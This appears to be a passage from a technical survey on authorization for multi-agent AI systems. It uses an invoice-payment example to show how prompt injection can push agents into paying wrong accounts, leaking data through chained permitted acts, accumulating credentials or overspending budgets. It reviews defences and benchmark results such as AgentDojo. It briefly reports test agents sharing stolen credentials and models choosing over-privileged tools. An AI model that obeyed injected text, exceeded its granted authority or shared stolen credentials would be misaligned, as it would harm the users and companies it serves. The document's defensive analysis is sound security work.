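The identity company Auth0 warns against defining a GitHub tool that takes the access token as an input, because the model then has to write out the token whenever it uses the tool. The token ends up in the text the model works from, in every log line and possibly in the data for later training. Hidden instructions could also get the model to repeat it. A broker avoids this by adding the credential after the model has written its request.

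Suppose the company puts a broker between the finance agent and the accounting system. The broker holds the private key that identifies the finance agent to the authorization server, and the token that arrived with Dana's job. When Dana asked for the payment, company software also opened a task record from her login session. It lists invoice 4471, the steps needed to pay it, the agents that may take part and an end time of 10:30. The software took the amount, €1,200, from a purchase order. The approval then goes through these steps:

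1. The finance agent's model outputs a request to use the tool `record_approval` for invoice 4471 and €1,200. The request contains no credential.
2. The software around the model adds the task number and sends the request to the broker, over a connection that identifies the finance agent.
3. The broker looks up the task. It confirms that the task is still open, that it includes this approval and that this agent may request it.
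4. The broker uses its private key and the job's token to obtain a new token from the authorization server. The new token works only at the accounting system, permits one approval of invoice 4471 for €1,200 and expires after one minute.
5. The broker attaches the token to the request and sends it. The accounting system makes its own checks and records the approval.
6. The broker removes any credentials from the reply, so the model receives only the result.

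A prompt injection could change what the model requests at step 1, but it could not extract a token that the model never received. The broker's log should contain an identifier for the token, not the token itself, so that an investigator could trace the approval but a thief who read the log would not get a usable token.

Some brokers instead return the token to the agent's software, which sends the request itself. This may require fewer changes to an existing agent, but an intruder who can run code in that software could copy the token and use it before it expires.

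Amazon's AgentCore Gateway takes the first approach. *Implement on-behalf-of token exchange for multi-tenant agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway*, a guide on the website of HKU SPACE, a Hong Kong college, describes how the gateway intercepts a tool call and identifies the customer organisation it concerns. A companion service then exchanges the token at that organisation's authorization server before the gateway makes the next call. The guide warns that a configuration mistake in the agent's software, the authorization server or the receiving service weakens security "silently". For instance, if the accounting system ignored the audience field, it would still accept every correct token, so nobody would notice the fault during normal work.

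A broker also can't protect a password that Dana types into a conversation with the agent. The Model Context Protocol's elicitation feature allows requests for more information from the user during a task. NIST warns that someone could use it to collect login details, and notes the protocol's advice against requesting sensitive information this way.

### Older systems that accept only fixed keys

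Many older systems accept only an API key, a fixed string that works like a password for programs. NIST points out that such a key doesn't prove who is calling and gives broad access to the service. A broker can keep the key away from agents and accept limited tokens in its place. If Dana's accounting system were of this kind, the arrangement would work as follows:

1. An administrator creates a new key, stores it in the broker and cancels the old one, since copies of the old key may remain in configuration files.
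2. The authorization server issues a one-minute token for one approval of invoice 4471. The token's audience is the broker, because the accounting system can't read tokens.
3. The finance agent's software sends the token and the request to the broker, which compares them.
4. The broker writes a new request from the invoice number and the amount it has checked, adds the fixed key and sends it to the accounting system.
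5. The broker records the agent, the task and Dana's name. The accounting system's own log shows only that someone used the key.

Step 4 matters because an older system may have one general command for several operations. If "update record" can both approve an invoice and change a supplier's account number, a broker that builds the command itself can limit it to an approval, while one that only added the key to whatever the agent sent would be a confused deputy.

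The finance agent now has a narrow, short-lived credential, but the accounting system still accepts any request with the key. Only the broker checks requests in detail, so a mistake in its rules could expose the whole accounting system. The company can reduce the risk by making the accounting system accept connections only from the broker. If the system offers keys with different permissions, the broker should use one that can approve invoices but not edit suppliers.

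Collecting keys in one place also makes the broker a valuable target, as Drift was when it held tokens for hundreds of companies. Separate brokers for payments and for less sensitive work would limit the loss from a break-in but would add systems to maintain.

### When a misled agent asks for the next credential

A sceptic could reply that a misled agent can ask for whatever credential it needs. The finance agent still has its real identity after a prompt injection, so it can request a token to change the supplier's account number. If the authorization server issues tokens to any agent that identifies itself correctly, it will grant the request. The token exchange would then add delay and another possible point of failure without protecting against the injection. The Hugging Face intruder obtained other services' tokens in much this way.

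This objection is correct about an issuer that checks only identity. It is much weaker if the issuer bases its decision on facts the agent can't change and requires a person's approval when those facts are not enough.

The task record supplies some of these facts. The finance agent's request to edit a supplier fails because Dana's task includes no such step. A second request to approve invoice 4471 fails because the agent has already used its one approval. *Agentic AI RFC 8693 IBM Verify Token Exchange SPIFFE*, a blog post about IBM's identity software, describes an issuer that reads similar details. An agent creating a user account sends the target system, the operation and the new user's address. The issuer checks those details and the scope against a policy, then issues or refuses a token.

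The agent writes those details, so the issuer needs an independent record to compare them with. Block's system includes a component that records the authority a user has consented to give. The agent must not be able to write to such a record. If a misled assistant could open a new task in Dana's name, it could obtain every credential the task required, and every check would pass.

A list of permitted actors prevents one agent from taking over another's part of the job. The assistant may read the mailbox and request a payment, but the authorization server would refuse it a token for the accounting system. An agent with no part in the job would get no token. The list doesn't restrict what the finance agent does within its own steps. To restrict that, the issuer needs the task record.

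The issuer can ask a person to approve a step outside the record. Dana might receive a message that the finance agent has asked to change the supplier's account number, and refuse because she asked only for a payment. The message should come from the issuer and state the actual operation, since a misled agent could describe the change as routine maintenance.

| Check | Time | Failures | Work for people |
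|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded task | A quick lookup | Blocks legitimate steps that nobody foresaw | Defining tasks and handling exceptions |
| Permitted actors | A quick lookup | Blocks a new or replacement agent until someone adds it | Keeping the list current |
| Human approval | Seconds to hours | Stops the job if the approver is away, and lets an attack through if they approve it carelessly | Reading every request |

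The software checks need not take long. *Solving the Identity Crisis for AI Agents* (Mathew, Borole and Huang, 2026) describes a production system at Uber that exchanges a token at every step, with at least 99% of exchanges taking less than 40 milliseconds. At 40 milliseconds each, five exchanges would add a fifth of a second to Dana's job, and 50 would add two seconds. An outage of the exchange service would be more disruptive, because agents with one-minute tokens would soon be unable to continue.

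The failure rate depends on how predictable the work is. The models in Noyan's tests omitted a necessary permission on 11% and 21% of tasks. At those rates, a company running 1,000 jobs a day would have 110 to 210 interruptions a day. A fixed list of steps for paying invoices should be interrupted less often, because most payments follow the same steps. An open-ended request such as "sort out our dispute with this supplier" would probably be interrupted more often.

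An agent that asks for approval too often can also lead people to click "allow" without reading. NIST compares this to an attack in which someone sends a person login notifications until they accept one. If Dana ran ten jobs a day and had to approve five credentials for each, she would receive 50 requests a day. Asking her only about the final payment would reduce that to ten, plus any exceptions. NIST also mentions AI developers' work on approved "flight plans" for an agent's actions. A plan that Dana approved before the agent read any outside material could serve as the task record.

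Permit, which sells authorization software, responds in *Uber Just Published the Agent Identity Blueprint* that verified agents, scoped tokens and records of earlier actors are only "the floor". It argues that security depends on authorization that accounts for intent. The task record offers a modest version of this by letting the issuer compare a request with what Dana asked for, without working out why the agent made it.

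Surapani and colleagues propose also checking where the information behind a request came from. If Dana had asked the agent to update the supplier's details, the task record would permit a new account number, but the issuer could still refuse one taken from an email, as *Trident* does. To do this, the company would have to track the source of each piece of information as agents read, summarise and pass it on. Surapani and colleagues list enforcing limits while an agent is working as one of the main unsolved problems.

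### What public MCP servers do

Evidence about current practice comes mostly from servers that anyone can reach over the internet. In May 2026, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues used two search engines for internet-connected systems to find 28,715 possible MCP servers (*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, 2026). They sent each one an opening message, and 7,973 replied as working servers.

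| How the server controls access | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

The researchers examined a random sample of the servers without authentication. Most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, but one was a company's internal customer database, which its operator had left open by mistake. Anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

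Zhou and colleagues then tested 119 of the OAuth servers in depth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Many could expose private information or let an attacker take over a user's account. Flaws in automatic registration of new clients, a method the Model Context Protocol has since deprecated, affected 96.6% of the servers tested. The researchers had started with 1,118 servers that advertised automatic registration, because they would have had to register with the others manually, one by one. They then excluded duplicates, servers that didn't work properly and 316 that companies had placed behind strict access controls. The sample was therefore not random, and the results describe open, self-service servers better than a company's internal ones.

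Of the 119 servers, 81 used a person's authorization to reach another service, a handoff like the one between the finance agent and the accounting system.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a later audit, found even less use of OAuth. Of the 414 servers tested in July 2026, 91.8% did not use it. That share can include servers that require a fixed key instead, so the comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%.

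Differences between the two samples probably explain much of the gap. Zhou and colleagues classified every working server they found through the two search engines. Padilla drew on eleven sources, including software package registries and directories of MCP servers, confirmed 640 servers and tested 414 of them. The tests simulated an outsider trying to use a server's tools without credentials, which is easiest where a server lets everyone in. Of 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one round, 41.6% had disappeared three days later, which suggests that a large share were quick experiments. The figures are therefore not evidence that developers abandoned OAuth between May and July.

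Padilla also found that the confirmed servers offered 687 tools that could run commands on the server's computer without access controls. In another case, an outsider could apparently make a server contact Amazon's internal metadata service, from which programs on a cloud computer can obtain credentials. Such a flaw could let someone with access to one tool get into a company's cloud account. Padilla inferred the flaw from a reply that took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3.

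Neither study measured whether credentials became narrower at a handoff. The 81 servers that reached a further service might have used tokens limited to one operation or tokens that covered everything in the user's account, and both would count as OAuth.

### Uber's internal agents

Surapani and colleagues found few documented deployments that could reliably trace every important action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let them contest it afterwards. Uber's system mainly addresses tracing actions to a person.

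Mathew and colleagues describe an engineer who asks an agent to deal with an alert. One agent finds that the alert is badly configured and passes the job to a monitoring agent, which proposes a change to the code. The proposal names the monitoring agent, but nobody can tell from it which engineer asked for the work. Uber's solution issues a new token for each step:

1. The program in which an agent runs obtains a SPIFFE identity.
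2. The agent's software sends this identity to Uber's token service, along with the token from the incoming request and the name of the next destination.
3. The token service checks a registry to confirm that this agent may run in that program. Without this check, one program could pose as another's agent.
4. The token service issues a token that lasts for minutes and works at only one destination. The token lists the engineer and every agent involved so far.
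5. The next agent checks the signature and the audience, then obtains its own token for Uber's MCP gateway.
6. The gateway decides whether the request may use the tool, removes sensitive data if necessary and forwards the request to the internal service.

The design restricts each token to one system. The gateway limits particular operations, using rules that can depend on both the engineer and the agent. Uber requires such rules for systems it classes as high risk. Mathew and colleagues call the tokens "scoped", but their sample tokens have no scope field, and they don't describe a check that each token carries less authority than the one before. A misled monitoring agent could therefore still get a token for the gateway, and the gateway's rules would have to stop any harmful request. Uber plans to add human approval and context-dependent permissions at a later stage.

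Thousands of Uber's agents used the system by May 2026. Uber's engineers first considered a separate proxy for calls between agents, but built the token exchange into the software kit that most of their developers already used. The kit could follow a request through an agent's own code, which a proxy outside the agent could not do alone. Developers who use Uber's standard A2A client get the token exchange automatically. Uber was still moving some agents that predate the system to the new client.

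### NIST's guidance

Few companies have Uber's engineering staff, so many will rely on outside guidance. In its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST asked how agents differ from other software, what information should identify them and which standards need to change. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

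In August, NIST argued in its first blog post on the subject that companies can already issue narrow tokens that work in only one system, though the standards still need to develop. The post also pointed to draft guidelines on managing tokens. On 15 September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers.

NIST published the second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), on 27 October. NIST had promised in the August post that this one would set out principles for durable agent designs. NIST also plans an online resource hub and formal publications on how to apply identity standards to agents.

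## Harm that correctly limited credentials still permit

Suppose Dana's company has followed all of this guidance. The authorization server issues a new token at every handoff, each token permits only what its step requires and works in only one system, and every receiving system checks it. The €1,200 can still go to the wrong account. Two permitted acts can together leak data, one agent can accumulate credentials from separate jobs, and two helper agents can spend the same money. Because the credentials are already correctly limited, the remedies have to limit other things, such as combinations of acts, the task as a whole or a shared sum of money.

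### The right amount to the wrong account

Suppose the finance agent's token for the bank permits one payment of €1,200 to any supplier on the company's list. Two suppliers have similar names, and the agent pays the wrong one. The bank accepts the payment because the token permits both the amount and the recipient. A dishonest supplier on the list could cause the same error deliberately by hiding text in a document that the agent reads.

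Restricting payment recipients outside the model works. *APort Vault* (2026) replayed 4,371 attacks written by people against 14 models that could make payments. When the model was the only safeguard, a payment went to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 tests. With an outside check on recipients, 25,370 payments went through and none reached a forbidden recipient. Those tests came from 790 separate attack sessions, so the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.38% per session. The check also can't determine which of several permitted recipients the user meant.

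The company could therefore name a single account in the token, but it needs a reliable source for the account number. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) tests a setup in which software summarizes a long conversation and a model writes the payment policy from the summary. In the test, a user gives their landlord's account number and asks about a notice that contains an attacker's account number. After the software summarizes the conversation, the user asks to pay the rent. The policy allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases because the summary listed both numbers side by side. A policy written from the user's own words never allowed it.

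A limit can also be missing because nobody supplied it. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) analyses the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in which signed "mandates" record what an agent may buy. In one attack, a merchant's tool returned a price range of $50 to $80 but no payee, and the shopping agent's software copied the range into the mandate without restricting the payee. The proposed fix is for the component that obtains the user's signature to display the exact maximum and point out a missing payee restriction. The display must also identify the payee properly. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that AP2's sample display shows a name chosen by the merchant, so two payees can look the same to the person approving.

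The account number for Dana's invoice should come from the company's supplier records, as in the *Trident* design. But the record itself may be wrong, perhaps because a fraudster persuaded an employee to change it last month, and in that case the credential would still match everything the company has on file.

The company may also learn too late that an attacker controls one of the agents. If the finance agent already has its token when the company discovers that an attacker controls the assistant, the token remains valid. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) proposes that a security problem anywhere in a chain should trigger a new decision on the requests that depend on it, while unrelated work continues.

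### Two permitted acts that leak data

Dana's mailbox also contains a price quote from a competing supplier. The invoice contains a hidden instruction for the assistant to copy that price into the payment reference, the short message shown to the recipient. The assistant is allowed to read the mailbox and request the payment, and the finance agent pays the right amount to the right account. The supplier that sent the invoice then sees its competitor's price on its bank statement.

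Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, call this problem permission laundering. In their example, an agent reads a salary spreadsheet, combines it with public figures, summarises both and emails the summary outside the company. Each call is permitted, but together they leak salary data. The paper cites an earlier study that found 365 vulnerabilities involving several tools in 19 of 20 agent applications.

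One remedy is to ban certain combinations of actions within a session. In Muruaga's design, an enforcement point records the types of action the agent has already taken in the session. If the policy bans combining reads of confidential data with messages sent outside the company, a request to send such a message fails once the agent has read something confidential. An attacker might avoid this ban by having the agent read the data, write it to a file and send the file internally, so the policy can also ban longer sequences.

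Muruaga proves that these bans prevent every harmful outcome if each outcome requires at least one particular pair of actions and the policy bans such a pair for each one. Once one action in a banned pair is on record, the enforcement point refuses the other. The proof also requires the enforcement point to decide on requests one at a time, because two simultaneous requests could otherwise both pass before either was on record.

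Banning pairs of actions is too coarse a way to prevent the leak through the payment reference. Dana's job consists of reading mail and requesting a payment, so banning that pair would stop the job. Muruaga allows a ban to be lifted for a task that needs both actions, but lifting it here would also allow the leak.

Jiang and colleagues track the data instead. Each piece of data carries a list of the destinations it may still reach, and data that a tool produces from several inputs may go only where all of them could go:

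*B*(output) = *Pass*(tool) ∩ *B*(input 1) ∩ … ∩ *B*(input *k*)

Here *B* is the list of permitted destinations, and *Pass* is the maximum list for anything the tool produces. In the salary example, the spreadsheet's contents may appear on the user's screen but may not leave the company, while the public figures may go anywhere. The summary inherits the spreadsheet's restriction, so the attempt to email it outside the company fails.

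The system cannot tell which words in a model's input influenced its output, so it treats everything the model has read as a possible source. In Dana's case, this would keep the competitor's price from reaching the bank, but it would also block a legitimate payment reference, because the assistant read the invoice number in the same mailbox. The company could have ordinary software take the reference from the purchase order, or it could grant a signed, single-use exception for that request only.

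Jiang and colleagues built this as a proxy between agents and their MCP servers and tested it with five models on 82 tasks, 56 of which contained attacks. Without the proxy, between 25.2% and 67.8% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With it, between 0% and 4.8% succeeded, and the agents still completed 96% to 100% of the ordinary tasks. The researchers chose tasks that concentrate on this weakness, so the rates without the proxy don't show how often such leaks occur in normal work. Most of the remaining failures involved scripts or system commands whose effects the proxy could not observe. Preventing a leak that spans two agents, like the one in Dana's case, would also require sending the list of destinations with the data at the handoff.

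### Checking acts against a declared task

A role may permit actions unrelated to the current job. For example, the finance role allows adding suppliers, although Dana asked only for a payment. Muruaga requires a declaration at the start of a session that can exclude such actions. The declaration lists permitted resources and actions, and it can also list resources that are off limits regardless of what else it permits. The agent cannot change the declaration.

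For Dana's invoice, the declaration might allow reading invoice 4471, approving it and paying it, and put the payroll off limits. An attempt to add a supplier would then fail. In the previous section, the broker made a similar check against the task record when an agent requested a credential. Muruaga's check applies to each act, so it also covers acts for which the agent already has a credential.

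The company can introduce the check gradually. In the strict mode, the enforcement point refuses actions outside the declared task. Two milder modes allow them but record a warning or mark them for review, so the company can find what it left out of its declarations before it starts blocking work.

Credentials limited to a declared task still permit harmful acts of the same kind as the legitimate ones. If the declaration allows "payments to suppliers", the agent can still pay the wrong supplier.

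### Muruaga's experiments

Muruaga first used InjecAgent, a benchmark in which text returned by one tool contains an attacker's instructions for the agent to use another. Of its 1,054 cases, 544 are attempts at data theft and 510 are attempts at direct harm through a single act. Muruaga assumed the agent would attempt the attacker's call and checked whether the controls would block it.

| Attacks that succeed in InjecAgent | No controls | All bans in place | One banned pair removed |
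|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | 100% | 0% | 39.9% |
| Direct harm | 100% | 60.4% | 82.0% |
| All attacks | 100% | 29.2% | 60.2% |

Data theft takes two steps, reading the data and sending it, so banning the combination stops it. Most of the direct harm takes only one permitted act, such as the payment to the wrong account. The ban also depends heavily on a complete list of banned pairs. As the last column shows, leaving out a single pair let about 217 of the 544 thefts through.

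The bans also depend on assigning each tool the right type of action. In Agent Security Bench, another set of attacks, the bans stopped all 200 disruptive attacks but only 140 of the 200 stealthy ones. The other 60 used data-export tools that the test setup had classified as "write" instead of "send outside". With the correct label, an existing ban would have blocked them.

The second main experiment is the AgentDojo test mentioned earlier, in which a malicious call follows the agent's first legitimate one. It covered 609 task-attack pairs in office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack, each run with and without the controls.

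| Attack in AgentDojo | Success without controls | Success with controls | Main reason for the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration (sending data or money out) | 75% to 100%, depending on the area | 0% | Banned combinations |
| Destruction (such as deleting files) | 38.6% | 4.0% | Declared task |
| Manipulation (such as changing a scheduled payment) | 90.5% | 12.1% | Declared task |

With the controls on, 18 attacks succeeded. In 14 of them, the declared task allowed the type of action the attack used. Twelve of those created calendar entries and two changed scheduled payments. The other four deleted files, which was possible because the policy did not ban reading followed by deleting. Some attacks failed even without the controls because the agent did not yet have the data they needed.

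These results are good evidence for banning combinations and declaring tasks, but they provide little evidence about narrowing credentials at handoffs. InjecAgent and AgentDojo each test one agent with a set of tools, so no agent passes authority to another. Muruaga tested narrowing only in 99 constructed chains of two to eight handoffs, where the software correctly allowed 23 requests and refused the other 76. This shows that the software follows its own rules, including those behind the theorem that reachable damage cannot grow, but the test did not measure how many attacks narrowing would stop in a working system.

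Progent, which checks each tool call against a written policy, also reduced attack success in AgentDojo to 0% in Muruaga's test, with about the same rate of completed tasks. Similar protection is therefore possible without any mechanism for chains of agents, at least on AgentDojo, which has no such chains.

### Credentials that add up in one agent

Dana's company separates duties so that nobody can both change a supplier's account number and approve a payment to that supplier. Dana approves payments, and a colleague in purchasing maintains the supplier records. Both use the same finance agent. One morning, the agent holds a token from the colleague for correcting a supplier's account number and a token from Dana for paying that supplier's invoice.

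Each token is narrower than the authority of the person behind it. If *D* and *E* are the requests that Dana and her colleague may make, and *d* and *e* are the requests that the two tokens permit, then:

*d* ⊆ *D* and *e* ⊆ *E*, but *d* ∪ *e* ⊄ *D* and *d* ∪ *e* ⊄ *E*

The agent can therefore do something that neither person could do alone. If hidden text misled it, it could use the colleague's token to enter an attacker's account number and Dana's token to send the money there. The intersection rule doesn't prevent this, because it limits each chain of authority separately and the agent holds tokens from two chains.

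An MCP server can also accumulate permissions. *AI Identity* points out that an agent logged in to a server may gain access to every tool there without a further check. An attacker who takes over the server gets the combined permissions of all its tools.

A ban on combining edits with approvals would help only if the enforcement point connected the two jobs. Muruaga's records cover one session at a time. In a test of 24 attack variants designed to defeat the controls, 23 failed. The one that succeeded split the reading and the sending between two sessions. Muruaga lists this as a known limitation and suggests keeping a record across sessions.

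Dana's company could keep such a record for each supplier instead of each session. The accounting system would then refuse to approve a payment if the same agent had recently changed the account number, whoever had asked for the change. The company could also run a separate copy of the finance agent for each job, with only that job's credentials. This would stop one misled copy from using both tokens, but only if the copies couldn't exchange credentials, as OpenAI's test agents did when they shared stolen ones on a message board.

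The company also has to decide whose permission counts when several people have a stake in an act. *SARC* (2026) distinguishes an "all-of" rule, under which everyone concerned must authorise the act, from an "any-of" rule, under which one person's authority is enough. It warns against systems that adopt "any-of" by default without disclosing it. Under an "all-of" rule, paying a supplier whose account number had just changed would need authority from both Dana and her colleague, but the payment would have to wait if either was away.

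Surapani and colleagues count the lack of limits on accumulated authority among the main gaps in agent authorization.

### Two agents and one allowance

Dana's department has €1,200 left in its monthly allowance. The finance agent asks two helpers to each pay a different €1,200 invoice. Each helper has a token for one payment of that amount and checks the allowance before paying. Both find €1,200 available and pay, so the department spends €2,400.

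Narrowing a permission doesn't limit its total use, because two agents can each hold a usable copy. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents on blockchains, describes the general problem that rules on the amount and recipient of each transaction don't account for total spending or for strategies that use several transactions.

If all payments go through one system, it can check the allowance and deduct the money in a single step, so a second payment that would exceed the allowance fails. *ActWithin* (2026) assumes such a system in its analysis of payments that a company has signed in advance, possibly in several alternative versions. An attacker who controls the agent can choose any version, reorder the payments or retry them. The shared check must still keep the total result within what the company approved.

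A single check is harder to provide when the helpers work in different places or lose their connection. The finance agent could divide the allowance between them beforehand, but Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, show how this can fail. In a version with Dana's figures, the department has €2,400 and each helper receives €1,200:

1. Helper B makes its payment.
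2. Helper A sends its payment order, but the reply gets lost.
3. After waiting for a while, the finance agent assumes that A has failed and gives A's €1,200 to B.
4. B makes a second payment.
5. A's original payment goes through after all, so the department has spent €3,600.

The mistake is at step 3, where the finance agent treats silence as proof that nothing happened. Zhu and Wang's solution gives every part of the allowance exactly one owner and keeps money set aside for as long as the outcome of a payment is unknown:

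1. When the finance agent gives money to a helper, the same amount disappears from its own balance.
2. Before paying, the helper reserves the most that the payment could cost. The reservation specifies the payment, the recipient and an identifier that stays the same if the helper tries again.
3. The helper's record-keeping software moves the reserved money into quarantine and signs a permit for the payment. It does both before the order leaves.
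4. A gateway in front of the payment service checks the permit. If the same order arrives twice, the gateway returns the first result and doesn't pay again.
5. A signed receipt turns the quarantined money into spent money and releases anything left over. Signed proof that the payment did not happen, and no longer can, releases all of it. Without either, the money stays in quarantine or the company writes it off for good.

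At every moment, the following equation holds:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + spent + written off = issued

In Dana's case, after A's reply gets lost, €1,200 is spent and €1,200 is in quarantine. Together these account for the full €2,400 issued, so nothing is left to give to B.

To replace A, the company gives the new helper a higher generation number, and the gateway stops accepting new orders from the old generation. An order the gateway has already accepted may still go through, so the money for it stays in quarantine.

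Zhu and Wang also prove that the money must be divided beforehand if helpers are to work while disconnected. Suppose one payment remains, neither of two disconnected helpers owns it, and each must decide whether to approve a request using only its own information. Neither helper can tell whether the other has also received a request, so if each would approve when only it is asked, both will approve when both are asked. A company must therefore assign the last payment to one helper in advance or accept that a disconnected helper may have to refuse.

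They used a program to check all 16,592 distinct states of a small model of the design, with two agents and two units of allowance, and found no overspending. When they changed the rules to refund money after a timeout, the program soon found a sequence of steps that exceeded the limit. They also ran ten scenarios on a prototype with real databases, killing its processes nine times at awkward moments, such as after a payment but before the reply. Spending stayed within the allowance in all ten, and a separate checker detected the faulty refund rule when they put it back. The median response time in each scenario was between 9.7 and 12.0 milliseconds on one computer.

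The tests covered only small cases, and the prototype did not transfer money between separate databases. The guarantee also requires every payment to pass through a gateway that recognises repeated orders and can report the outcome of each. If Dana's bank could not report outcomes, a lost reply could leave €1,200 unusable indefinitely. Even with everything in place, a misled helper could still send its own €1,200 to the wrong supplier.

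### The cost of limits that are too tight

Muruaga's controls also stopped some legitimate work. The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed across 949 pairs of a task and an attempted injection. In the strict setting, the system refused every action that needed a person's approval, while the other setting simulated a person who approved such actions.

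| Area | No controls | Strict | With simulated approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Slack | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

The losses mentioned earlier, 13.9 percentage points in the strict setting and 8.6 with simulated approval, are averages over all 949 combinations. In banking, the strict controls prevented agents from completing more than a quarter of the tasks they had completed without them. The 8.6-point loss assumes that someone is always available to give approval, and the experiment did not measure the time and attention this takes. Every run contained an attempted injection, so the loss in ordinary work could be different.

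The timing of a ban can matter as much as the ban itself. Noyan tested rules that removed a permission before a task began if the department's role contained a forbidden pair of permissions. One rule removed web requests from any department that could also read uploaded files. In three departments, the rules reduced risk-weighted exposure by 11.5% to 13.6% but blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 would never have used both permissions. A ban that takes effect only when an agent tries to use the second permission of a pair should avoid nearly all of these failures, though Noyan did not test one.

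Badly written limits can let attacks through and also block ordinary work. The proxy built by Jiang and colleagues relies on descriptions of where each tool gets its data and where the tool can send that data. With descriptions written by experts, the proxy blocked every attack in a separate test and let every ordinary task finish. With naive descriptions, it blocked only 27.3% of attacks, and agents completed half of the ordinary tasks. Giving the people who write the descriptions a checklist raised the blocking rate to 90.9% with no loss of ordinary work.

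When limits stop necessary work, the easiest fix is to grant broad permission again. If the finance agent kept failing on invoices with unusual tax codes, an administrator might give it general write access to the accounting system. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes how a broad grant helps an agent finish its task but also leaves it with unnecessary authority that could be exploited through an injected instruction.

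Agents also tend to use broad permissions when they have them. The same paper cites a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 models chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases. According to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), models make such choices more often after a tool fails, and an instruction to use the least privilege then helps only a little. Labelling tools with their privilege level worked better when combined with such an instruction, but the paper still recommends enforcement outside the model.

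An agent that can reach a broad credential meant only for emergencies is likely to use it regularly. It would be safer for the agent to request only the missing permission, such as permission to enter a tax code on invoice 4471, and for the issuer to decide whether to grant it. If the same request recurred, the company could add that permission to the standard task and leave the rest of the role alone.

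### Comparing workflows with and without new credentials

No published study appears to have run the same job across several systems with and without a new, narrower credential at each handoff, though two experiments come close.

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tests protected and unprotected versions of a four-agent chain. A supervisor passes a task to a researcher, a validator reviews the result, and an executor acts on a database of email records. The protected version requires a signed, single-use token for the task, and the executor also checks each request against a separate policy. The unprotected version has neither safeguard but uses the same agents, prompts and tasks, and faces the same attacks.

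In one attack, a compromised validator forged its approval. All the unsafe actions in the test went through without protection, but none did with it, even though the attacker still controlled the validator. Safin and colleagues then tested the two protections, a token and a policy check, separately against an attacker who had the key for signing tokens. The policy check stopped everything on its own, but the token stopped nothing.

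This result strongly supports checking requests at the receiving end, but it is weaker evidence for new credentials. The check happened only at the last step, and nothing narrowed the authority along the way. The attacker also had the signing key, so the token was worthless from the start. In Dana's company, the authorization server would hold that key, not the agents, so the result doesn't show how much a properly issued token would have prevented.

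In a second attack, a document contained a forged approval, which often led the validator to refuse legitimate tasks. Credentials do not address this problem, and the validator refused 49.1% of legitimate tasks even with the token and policy checks on. Adding another model call to remove such claims before the review reduced this to 7.4%. The forged approvals caused no unsafe actions, even without any protection.

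Donno and colleagues also compared four configurations of one workflow in their medical reimbursement experiment. All 400 ordinary runs succeeded, 100 in each configuration, so the added checks did not block legitimate claims in that fixed workflow. The configurations differed in the evidence sent with a request, but none required authority to shrink at each handoff, so the experiment did not measure the benefit of narrowing authority.

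A direct test would run the same jobs and attacks on three systems, one with a shared account, one with a single limited token for the whole job, and one with a new token at each handoff. The other controls would have to be the same in all three, since Muruaga's results show how much they can achieve alone. Surapani and colleagues want evaluations of agent authorization to report wrongly refused requests, delays and the number of approvals people must give, as well as the attacks prevented.
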